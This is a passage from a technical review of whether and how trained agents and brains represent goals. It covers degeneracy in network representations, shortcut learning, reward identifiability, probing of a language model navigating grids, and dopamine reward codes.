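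The team took an evolved network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and the image is built from only 24 distinct patterns of activity. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers that treat the two sides separately, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense.

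Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. To check whether rotating the activity would reveal a hidden order, they examined its main directions of variation and also changed the weights along random directions. The trained network remained disorganised, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

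The demonstration is vivid, but it covers only the skull and two other images. The evolved networks also had an unusual history, since they grew from simpler ones as people selected what they found interesting. The case for fracture in language models rests mostly on analogy. In one example, GPT-3 (2020) added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese.

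The zippering theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks, whose units compute functions such as sines and bell curves. But the trained network used many more patterns than the picture needs, which suggests that ordinary training may not produce the economy the theorem assumes. Fracture would be a serious obstacle for goals, because a system might pursue the same goal in two settings through unconnected mechanisms, and an inspector who found one could mistake it for the whole goal.

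Braun and colleagues deliberately produced a similar mismatch. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activity for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. In a stricter test, they allowed only changes that keep the output exactly the same, including duplicating units, rescaling them and adding units that have no effect on the output. These changes alone scrambled the similarity matrix.

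Yamins and Nayebi's theory allows for these changes. It treats rescaled and duplicated units as matches and ignores units whose output is never used. Yamins and Nayebi also show that duplication alone can change a similarity matrix beyond recognition. The disagreement is therefore about how much redundancy real networks contain. Braun and colleagues' noise tests give some reason to expect less redundancy, because random changes to the weights harmed the networks with rescaled, duplicated or unused units sooner than the originals.

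### Large and small features

Two networks can also compute the same things but represent them with very different prominence. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had its own single output. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity, while the hard one explained only about 5 percent.

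Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, because networks usually learn the easy feature first. When the experimenters taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of x and y is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check for x without y and for y without x. The first method produces the same activity whether x or y is the true one, and the second produces the same activity whether both are true or neither is. Each code loses a distinction that the other preserves, so no map of any kind can convert one into the other. When the experimenters taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the inputs relevant to it, the gap disappeared.

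These two codes are a clear case of degeneracy that no harmless relabelling removes. The argument from bends can't exclude either code, because there are only four separate inputs, and the bends can lie in many places between those inputs without affecting any output.

The hard feature mattered to the network's output even though its signal was weak. Adding a pattern of activity for it flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing the other answer, and this took a smaller push than for the easy feature. But someone inspecting the main directions of variation would have seen two clusters that reflected only the easy feature. Comparisons between networks were misleading in the same way. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one, while networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to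 one another.

The bias is common but not universal. Rarer features also took up less of the activity, and Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found related effects in transformers. But one family of image networks favoured shape over colour despite learning shape more slowly, and some combinations of training methods slightly favoured the hard feature. Predicting how prominent a goal will be would therefore require details of the training method as well as the task. If goals are like the hard feature in being complex, learned late or rarely relevant, they may take up little of the activity even where they fully control what the system does.

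### Stopping at a shortcut

In those experiments, the networks eventually learned everything the task required. Training can also stop at a shortcut, a rule that works on most or all of the training data but depends on something incidental. This objection differs from degeneracy. If the shortcut scores worse than the best solution, the second premise fails because training has not come close enough to the optimum.

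Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, try to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. They assume that the shortcut needs larger weights than the intended solution. Weight decay, a standard form of the penalty on squared weights, shrinks all weights by a fixed proportion at each step, so the sum of squared weights falls exponentially. If that sum is V₁ for the shortcut and V₂ for the intended solution, the time needed to get from one to the other is, up to a constant factor,

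T = log(V₁/V₂) / ηλ,

where η is the size of the training steps and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With V₁ ten times V₂, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, T is about 23,000 steps. If the decay is too weak, training ends before the network leaves the shortcut, and if it is too strong, the network can't learn properly at all.

The experiments used photographs from ten classes with coloured borders added. In most of them, the border colour matched the class in 95 percent of the training images. The networks were then tested on images without borders. A six-layer network classified 78 percent of these correctly when the colour had matched in half the training images, and about 59 percent when it had matched in 95 percent of them. When the colour had always matched, the network got 10 percent right, which is no better than guessing. In that last case, nothing in the training data favours the real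 features over the border.

The effect of weight decay was less clear. The weights grew and then shrank at intermediate strengths, as the theory implies. Weak decay should have left the six-layer network relying on the border, but the network did at least as well on borderless images with weak decay (58 to 69 percent) as with intermediate decay (55 to 58 percent). A larger network fit the expected pattern, doing best at the intermediate strength. The predicted relation between the delay and λ did not hold.

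Results on more natural images were poorer. In Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually gives away the type of bird, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background stayed between about 7 and 9 percent at every strength of weight decay. In their summary, Truong and Truong count two of six predictions as confirmed for Waterbirds, but elsewhere in the paper they count one of four. For CelebA, where networks had to detect smiles and could use hair colour as a shortcut, they count four of six, although stronger weight decay lowered accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 89 to 87 percent. All six predictions held for modular arithmetic, but they leave the full details to another paper. They attribute the failures to a missing condition, that the size of the weights must cleanly separate the shortcut from the intended solution. Because they added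 this condition in response to the experiments, the failures can't count as successful predictions.

The assumption about weights is also doubtful. In the four-point network at the start, reading the class from a strong cue took smaller weights than working it out from x and y, so weight decay would keep such a network relying on the cue. Truong and Truong themselves assume that the shortcut has the smaller weights when they argue that training reaches it first. Until someone can calculate beforehand how large the weights for each solution must be, forecasters can't use the theory to predict which shortcuts will last.

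### How much agreement a forecast needs

A forecast about goals may not need a strictly unique representation. Suppose a probe reads an agent's target from its hidden activity h as the weighted sum a·h. If a second network has activity Qh, a probe with weights aQ⁻¹ reads the same target, because aQ⁻¹Qh = a·h. A forecaster who predicts that the target will be linearly readable can therefore be right about both networks without knowing which neurons carry it in either. Each network only needs its own trained probe. Reusing the old one would fail. Braun and colleagues found that a fixed linear probe quickly lost accuracy as the network's weights drifted among equally good solutions.

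Weak alignment is enough for this purpose, and strong alignment matters mainly for predicting which unit to edit. But even weak alignment can fail when the target depends on a combination of features, as the two codes for "exactly one of x and y" show. In such cases, a forecaster could at best list the possible codes for the inspector to look for. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues add the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. A system could in principle use a variable at every step without ever holding it in a readable form. Such computation is very slow, which may be one reason trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

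Decoding a variable from a network's activity also doesn't show that the variable is the network's goal. Braun and colleagues' linear networks could carry irrelevant information in the hidden layer and cancel it before the output, and the same hidden layer can support different functions if the output weights differ. Two agents might have identical hidden activity and differ only in how the last layer turns it into moves.

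The theorems compare networks only on the task's inputs. In mazes where the only red object is also the only cross, a unit that detects red and a unit that detects crosses match perfectly by the standard of strong alignment, so the theorems can't separate the two goals.

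## What it is to represent a goal, and when a task requires it

The argument's fourth premise is that a near-optimal agent represents its goal as a separate variable. To check this, we need some idea of what such a variable would look like. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, start from two properties that most formal accounts of goals share. An agent with a goal does what its knowledge suggests will achieve that goal, and goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured will lengthen their practice runs gradually, and will start stretching if they learn that it helps.

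Combining goals is different from combining the behaviour they produce. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes it would take for each goal could send it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If it combined the goals first, it would plan a route to all three. An agent that has to recombine goals therefore has a reason to represent them separately from the actions they lead to.

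### Five ways to carry a goal

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with food in cell 5. An agent that reliably walks to the food could carry its goal in any of these forms:

- **A stored target.** Some activity stands for "cell 5", and the network combines it with a map of the corridor to choose each move.
- **A reward estimate.** The network holds a number for how much reward each cell contains, here 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.
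- **A value function.** The network holds the value of each cell, which also counts later reward. If each step still to go multiplies the food's worth by 0.9, cells 1 to 4 have values of about 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9.
- **A set of context-dependent drives.** Several tendencies compete, and conditions determine their strength. The agent might head for food when hungry and for water in cell 1 when thirsty.
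- **A habit in the weights.** The connections turn the sight of any cell into a step to the right, and no activity stands for food or for cell 5.

As long as nothing changes and the agent stays hungry, all five produce the same walk. Psychologists tell goals from habits by changing the reward, a method called devaluation. In one version, the experimenter moves the water that a rat has learned to find. The rat had a goal if it soon stops visiting the old place, and a habit if it keeps going there.

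Other forms lead to different behaviour when the layout changes. Suppose a new door joins cell 1 to cell 5. The shortest route from cell 2 to the food is now two steps, going left. An agent with a stored target or a reward estimate can work this out once it knows about the door. An agent that follows its old value function still turns right and takes three steps, because cell 3 has a value of 0.81 and cell 1 only 0.66. The agent with a habit makes the same mistake. If these last two agents could choose where to start, the old value function would favour cell 4 over cell 2, while the habit would give no basis for choosing.

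### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho sort out such cases with the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of a sentence, and semantics, its meaning. Two sentences of different form can describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, they treat rewards as the smallest parts of a goal and value as the sum of rewards over time, averaged over chance. The goal's meaning is a ranking of policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Two goal representations mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way, though one may be more useful. For example, eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

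The meaning of an agent's goal is what the agent pursues, and the form is how its network encodes that goal. The training objective scores policies, so it directly affects the meaning. It affects the form only through whatever makes some forms easier to learn, store or compute with than others.

Some meanings can't be expressed in a given goal language. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones fit no reward that depends only on the agent's current situation. For example, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each of which has a left and a right door to the other. The acceptable policies are to use the left door in both rooms or the right door in both. The two mixed policies, which use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, are unacceptable. Each policy's total reward is one amount for its choice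 in the first room plus another for its choice in the second. The totals of the two acceptable policies therefore add up to the same sum as those of the two mixed policies, because each pair uses every door once. So the acceptable policies can't both beat both mixed ones. An inspector who searched only for a reward estimate for each state would miss a goal of this kind. Abel and Ho list more expressive languages, including temporal logic and programs that compute rewards.

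### How much the corridor requires

Now suppose the reward moves between episodes. The agent starts in cell 3, and a signal shows it only once which of the other four cells holds the reward. The agent always sees which cell it is in. How much it has to remember about its goal depends on the rest of the task.

If the episode ends when the agent reaches the reward, the agent needs only one bit, for whether to go left or right. An agent that walks left reaches cell 2 first, and if the reward is not there, the episode continues and the agent moves on to cell 1. After the first step, it no longer needs that bit, because the best move is always left in cell 2 and right in cell 4.

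If the agent has to declare that it has arrived, it needs two bits at the start because it has to tell all four targets apart. In cell 2, for example, it should stop if the reward is there and keep going if the reward is in cell 1. After the first step, its position determines the direction, so it needs only one bit besides its position to know whether to stop.

Suppose instead that the episode ends on arrival but the agent must also predict its value at the start, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The correct prediction is 0.9 for a reward one step away and 0.81 for a reward two steps away. The agent now needs one bit for direction and one for distance. It can't work out the direction from the value alone, because the value is 0.9 whether the reward is in cell 2 or cell 4. The incentive to store the distance is weak, since an agent that always predicted 0.855 would have an average squared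 error of only about 0.002. A modest penalty on activity or weights might outweigh the benefit of storing the distance.

If the reward is always in cell 5, the agent doesn't need to store anything about the reward's location in its activity. The weights can make the agent step right everywhere and, if the task requires it, make a declaration in cell 5.

These figures are minimums, and an agent might copy the whole signal into memory even where one bit would be enough. But they show that a forecaster can't infer that an agent has a goal variable just because it reliably reaches a goal. The forecaster needs to know how the goal varies between episodes and which outputs depend on the difference.

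### Judging by behaviour or by mechanism

Researchers have tried to define goal-directedness by a system's behaviour or by its internal states. MacDermott and colleagues take the behavioural approach, counting a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that its choices are what one would expect if it were optimising for that goal. Xu and Rivera take a mechanistic approach, training classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems from their internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise both approaches in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

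Their first objection to the behavioural definition uses the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese there, so MacDermott's measure is zero whether the mouse is searching for cheese or wandering. It is also unclear how specifically to describe the goal, since a mouse that eats a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Adding a second mouse that reacts to the first makes the calculations grow exponentially. Everitt and colleagues have answered part of the criticism by first measuring what a system can do and then how far it uses that ability, which separates a lack of motivation from a lack of skill.

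Rajcic and Søgaard argue against the mechanistic approach on the grounds that different systems can realise the same goal in different ways, which is the degeneracy problem again. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow will find cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze. Similarly, in the corridor, an agent that remembers only "left" still reaches cell 1, because the episode doesn't end in cell 2.

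They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. That conclusion is too strong because, unless one function solved both tasks, the two groups of networks must have differed in their weights, and the classifier missed the difference. This is unsurprising given earlier results showing that reordering or rescaling units can change the weights drastically without changing what a network computes. The networks also only classified inputs and did not act, so an example from biology is more relevant. El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in mice that track progress through a task, and Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing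 it explicitly.

Two tests can check a forecast of a goal representation, which is a narrower claim than saying that a system is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They may be right about goal-directedness in general.

To test decoding, the experimenter checks whether a probe can read the target from the network's activity in new situations. The target has to vary independently of everything else the network might track. In the first version of the corridor task, a probe that outputs "left" may have decoded the target or only the next move.

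To test for causal use, an experimenter changes that activity and checks whether the agent's goal changes. If the experimenter replaces the activity for one target with the activity for another, the agent should head for the new target from any starting point, by whatever route is open. DeepMind's navigation agent passed this kind of test when the team replaced its stored pattern. An agent that acts from habit fails both tests, however well it performs. Neither test distinguishes between goals that always coincide, such as the red things and crosses in the earlier mazes.

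### What competence requires

Selection theorems assume only that an agent does well at certain tasks, and they prove what internal structure it must then have. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example that also uses a corridor of five cells. A move left succeeds with probability p_L and a move right with probability p_R, and after a failed move the agent stays where it is. A successful move outward from either end leads back to the middle. The agent has to reach one of the ends and return to the middle on the next step. It can retry on the way to the end, but the last move has to work the first time, so its chance of success is p_L if it keeps going left and p_R if it keeps going right. A competent agent's first step therefore reveals which direction is more reliable.

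In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use an agent's choices to estimate probabilities. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30 percent of the time. The agent succeeds if it first presses L and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or if it first presses R and the door then opens more than k times. A competent agent should press R when k is small and L when k is large, switching near k = 30. Repeating the test with different values of k shows where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of the probability without examining the agent's internals.

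The theorem covers agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The number δ is a form of regret. If P is the true probability of some transition in the environment, the estimate recovered from the agent differs from it by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step does not need to have such a model, because the same policy can be optimal for it whatever the probabilities are.

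In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The theorem establishes that the policy contains this information, but not that the network stores a model in a separate place or plans with it.

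The original proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes them in a different way, and limits average regret instead of regret for every goal.

Nayebi's proof turns prediction into betting. Suppose that an event will follow a given course of action with probability ½ + m, where m is called the margin, and the agent has to bet on whether it will happen. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning falls by 2mw. Regret is this loss as a share of the best achievable chance:

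δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25, the fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) is 2/3, so a regret of 0.05 means that w is 0.075. An agent that falls only 5 percent short of the best possible must choose the better bet 92.5 percent of the time, which it can't do without some way of predicting the event. With a margin of 0.01, an agent that always chose the worse bet would have a regret of only about 0.04, so we can't tell from an agent's competence whether it can predict near coin-flips.

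The same formula yields a result about memory. Suppose two different pasts lead to the same current observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.25. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet the same way after both. If it errs with probability w after one, it errs with probability 1 − w after the other, so its average error is one half and its average regret is at least 1/3. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes such pasts, much as a belief state does.

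It also requires what Nayebi calls regime variables, which track hidden conditions that can reverse which bet is best. A competent agent's memory has to reflect which condition it is in whenever that matters. Nayebi compares these variables to the emotional and bodily states that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. They are the closest the theorems come to context-dependent drives, but the proof requires only that the agent distinguish the conditions, not that any of them motivate it.

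Simple bets also aren't enough to recover an agent's full model. The best bet is the same whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so Nayebi recovers the probability by having the agent choose between the event and lotteries with known odds. And an agent can be competent without making distinctions that its tasks never test.

### Goals as inputs

In all these theorems, the experimenter supplies the goal with every question, so the theorems don't show that the agent has to keep a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the third side of a triangle with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method recovers a world model from a policy and a goal.

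They do apply to goals that an agent has to remember. When a signal shows the corridor agent its target only once, the target is part of the past, so the result about memory covers it. Suppose the agent has to declare arrival, but its memory does not distinguish a reward in cell 1 from a reward in cell 2. If it has to bet on whether the reward is in cell 2, it will be wrong half the time on average. The outcome is certain, so m is ½, the formula reduces to δ = w, and the agent's average regret is one half. The theorem is therefore consistent with the count of two bits.

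Like a belief state, such a memory doesn't determine what the agent pursues, since an agent that had to avoid the signalled cell would need the same memory. The theorems are even less informative about a goal that stays the same throughout training, because no task then tests whether the agent can distinguish it from any other. For such goals, the fourth premise needs support from elsewhere, such as the architecture or the course of training.

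### Why behaviour doesn't fix the reward

If competence doesn't reveal the form of a goal, one might hope that behaviour at least reveals the reward an agent pursues. It does so only up to a class of equivalent rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the central result. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For every move from state s to state s′, add to the reward

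γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same whatever Φ is.

Suppose the food in the corridor is in cell 5, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 in cell 2 and 0 everywhere else. The agent receives an extra 0.9 for entering cell 2 and loses 1 for leaving it. If it steps from cell 3 to cell 2 and back, it gains 0.9 and then loses 1 one step later, which counts as 0.9 after discounting. The gain and loss cancel, so the best policy is still to walk to the food. An agent with these numbers inside it would behave exactly like one that cared only about food, although someone who inspected the numbers might think it cared about cell 2.

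Without the penalty for leaving, an agent could shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever and collect bonuses worth about 4.7 in total, far more than the food. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a difference of potentials is the only change that is safe in every environment. Abel and Ho describe adding such a difference as a change of form that preserves meaning. In their example, a runner who enjoys beating the previous day's time must also dislike falling behind it. Otherwise, the best plan would be to repeatedly slow down and then improve.

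*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward, even in unlimited amounts. For each kind, it groups together all the rewards that would produce the same evidence, then examines whether the differences within a group matter for the intended use. For computing the best policy, for example, any reward with the same best policies will do. Mistakes can make evidence more informative. If someone comparing two courses of action errs more often when they are close in value, the error rate reveals how large the difference is, whereas comparisons without errors would reveal only which is better.

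Even an agent that makes informative mistakes does not reveal its reward completely. In a standard model of such an agent, better actions are more likely but not certain. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), observing its behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives one reward that always explains the behaviour, the logarithm of the agent's own policy. If the agent in cell 3 steps right 90 percent of the time, it may want the food in cell 5. But its behaviour can also be explained by a reward of −0.11 for stepping right and −2.30 for stepping left, the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1. This second explanation describes a habit and does not involve food.

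The two explanations predict the same behavior only while the corridor stays the same. When the door between cells 1 and 5 opens, an agent that wants food should usually turn left in cell 2, and an agent that likes stepping right should not. Until then, the agent's behavior doesn't show whether it has a goal or a habit. The bonus for cell 2 doesn't change what the agent does even after the door opens, because the gains and losses still cancel on every route.

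Further assumptions can narrow the class. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives a condition under which a reward that depends only on the agent's location can be determined up to an additive constant. The corridor meets this condition if episodes never end and pushing against an end wall leaves the agent in place. But the result assumes that the agent cares about places rather than ways of moving, which is the question in dispute. Observing the same agent in several environments is a better remedy, and Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning needs this to determine a reward fully.

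Watching an agent learn may not help. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the extra reward from a potential with one that receives only the original reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. In the corridor, an agent rewarded for entering cell 2 would be indistinguishable from one that started with a higher value estimate for entering cell 2.

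A forecaster who knows the training reward faces the same ambiguity about what the agent computes internally. An agent that computed the reward with a potential added would score as well as one that computed the original reward, so the objective alone gives no reason to expect either.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with one token per square, and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. Because the model was given the whole grid, the team could calculate the best moves exactly.

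The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and denser, as one would expect of an agent that pursues the goal with limited skill. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also tended to move towards useless keys. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in the same grid without a key.

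The team then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason about its move. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly, and 75.7 percent at best, while a linear probe identified 39.1 percent. A forecast that the model would represent the grid linearly at this point in the network would have been wrong. The hidden-layer probe's result also calls for some caution, because a more powerful probe can compute more of the grid itself rather than read it from the model's activity.

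The probe recognised the goal square in 83 to 99 percent of cases, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true location, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, while accuracy in reading the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Anyone looking for the goal would therefore do better to look before the model reasons. Similarly, the agent in the corridor needs less memory of its target once it has set off.

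Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's moves against the reconstructed grids and found that, on average, 82.5 percent were optimal for the reconstruction. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many errors came from mistaken beliefs and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a reconstruction with randomly placed errors would also make some wrong moves look right, and overall the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did.

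The test of causal use gave a weaker result. The team replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not change the model's choice of move. Replacements had an effect only when the team made them in all layers, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activity at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model represents its target. The probes could decode the goal's location, but the experiments did not find a separate variable that steers the model.

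The prompt also gave the model its goal, so the experimenters already knew which target to probe for. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the attraction to useless keys comes from training data, in which keys often mean progress in a game. If so, the model had this tendency before it saw the prompt, and a probe for the goal square would not have revealed it.

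## How goals, reward and value should be encoded, in brains and in trained agents

Theorists of vision can record natural scenes, but nobody can record all the rewards an animal meets in the wild. Theorists of reward have therefore used laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter decides how much water or juice the animal gets and how often. From these they have derived how neurons should encode reward, and compared the result with neural recordings. For artificial agents, theorists have derived codes for value and for the goal itself.

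### Dopamine neurons and the spread of possible rewards

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire faster when an animal gets more reward than it expected and slower when it gets less. In the standard theory, which comes from reinforcement learning, they all signal one number, the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the average reward expected. Learning shifts the expectation in proportion to this error.

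In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that different neurons rely on different predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic, which together describe the distribution of possible rewards. The idea came from AI, where agents that learn this distribution had outperformed agents that learn only the average. The objective is to predict the distribution, and the constraint is that each prediction can be updated only from its own errors.

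A small change to the learning rule, giving each prediction a different ratio of upward to downward learning rates, is enough to spread the predictions out over the possible rewards. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. A prediction V moves up by a₊(10 − V) after a 10 and down by a₋V after a 0, where a₊ and a₋ are the two learning rates. It settles where the two moves balance, at V = 10a₊/(a₊ + a₋). With equal learning rates, that is the average, 5. If a₊ is three times a₋, the prediction settles at 7.5, and if a₊ is a third of a₋, it settles at 2.5.

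This implies that the same middling reward should excite some dopamine neurons and inhibit others. It also implies that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should have higher reversal points. A neuron's reversal point is the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a rise.

Dabney and colleagues tested this on existing recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. After 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from half the trials predicted those in the other half (r = 0.58), so the differences between neurons were not just noise. Reversal points also showed the expected correlation with steepness. In a second task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of water. Of 31 neurons, ten responded to the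 50 percent odour significantly optimistically and nine significantly pessimistically. Chance alone would produce about three in total. The team could also reconstruct the rough shape of the reward distribution from the neurons' reversal points and slopes.

The recordings were old, but the theory was built for game-playing agents, not to fit the recordings, so they still count as support for it by the standard of use-novelty. An early study had reported that dopamine neurons differ in this way, but only in a footnote. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) later reported the same correlation in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, where neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from outcomes that were better or worse than expected.

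### An efficient code for reward

The distributional theory does not specify how strongly each neuron should fire. Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, derived this from an efficient code like those for vision. The objective is to convey as much information as possible about the size of a reward, and the constraints are a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average number of spikes. They assumed that each neuron's response is an S-shaped function of reward. The function's midpoint is the reward at which the response is half its maximum, and its gain is the maximum response.

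Let p(R) be how common a reward of size R is, and P(R) the share of rewards no larger than R. In the best populations,

density of midpoints at R ∝ p(R) / [1 − P(R)]^(1−α),

gain of a neuron with midpoint R ∝ 1 / [1 − P(R)]^α,

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The curves are also steepest where rewards are most common.

Raising the gain of a neuron with a high midpoint adds few spikes on average, because few rewards make it fire. If α is 1, a neuron with a midpoint above 90% of rewards should have five times the gain of one with a midpoint above 50%. If α is 0, the two should have the same gain, and the population should contain extra neurons with high midpoints instead. These two codes and all those in between are equally efficient. The objective and constraints therefore don't determine a single code, so Schütt and colleagues had to use data to choose one.

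They used the same mouse recordings and set α to 0.67 from the midpoints alone, which makes the ratio of gains in the example about three. They also fitted three other numbers to the neurons' thresholds (the rewards at which firing passes the spontaneous rate) and average gain. They did not fit how gain and slope vary across neurons, so this variation could test the theory. As the theory implies, gain rose with threshold (r = 0.64) and slope fell (r = −0.55). To their knowledge, nobody had reported either relation before. The measured response curves were shallower than predicted.

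A second test used recordings from two macaques that received 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 millilitres of juice. In one condition the three amounts were equally common, and in the other the middle amount came on 11 of 15 trials. Responses should be steeper when rewards cluster in the middle, and they were in 31 of 40 real neurons and 39 of 40 model neurons. This is weaker evidence, because the steepening was already the main finding of the original experiment and Schütt and colleagues fitted their model to the slopes.

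The link between steepness and reversal point doesn't single out one theory either. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, derived it from a different mechanism, in which neurons scale their responses to reward by constants that differ from cell to cell. How gain and slope relate to threshold distinguishes the theories better, because Schütt and colleagues' theory accounts for both relations and neither rival does without modification.

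The derivation covers only a single immediate reward that the animal gets without having to do anything. In that case, the reward and the change in the animal's prospects are the same, so the experiments can't show which one the neurons encode. Sousa (2024) extended the distributional code to cover the timing of rewards as well as their size.

### Value before the choice

An animal choosing between two options has to compare them before any reward arrives. When monkeys choose between juices, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, fire in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) asked whether these cells have the best possible response curves.

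If the objective is to transmit as much information as possible, a cell's response should follow the cumulative distribution of the offers. In one session, the monkey was offered zero drops of a juice on 39 trials, one drop on 169, two on 19 and three on 20. The cumulative shares are 16, 84, 92 and 100 percent, so an ideal cell would use most of its range to distinguish one drop from none. The real cells' response curves were nearly straight on average, and their small deviations did not follow the distribution of offers.

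Rustichini and colleagues therefore replaced the objective with the average value of the juice the monkey chooses. The best curves for this objective were not straight either. They then accepted straight curves as a constraint and found that the best slope spreads each cell's full firing range over the values currently on offer. The cells do adapt their slopes in this way.

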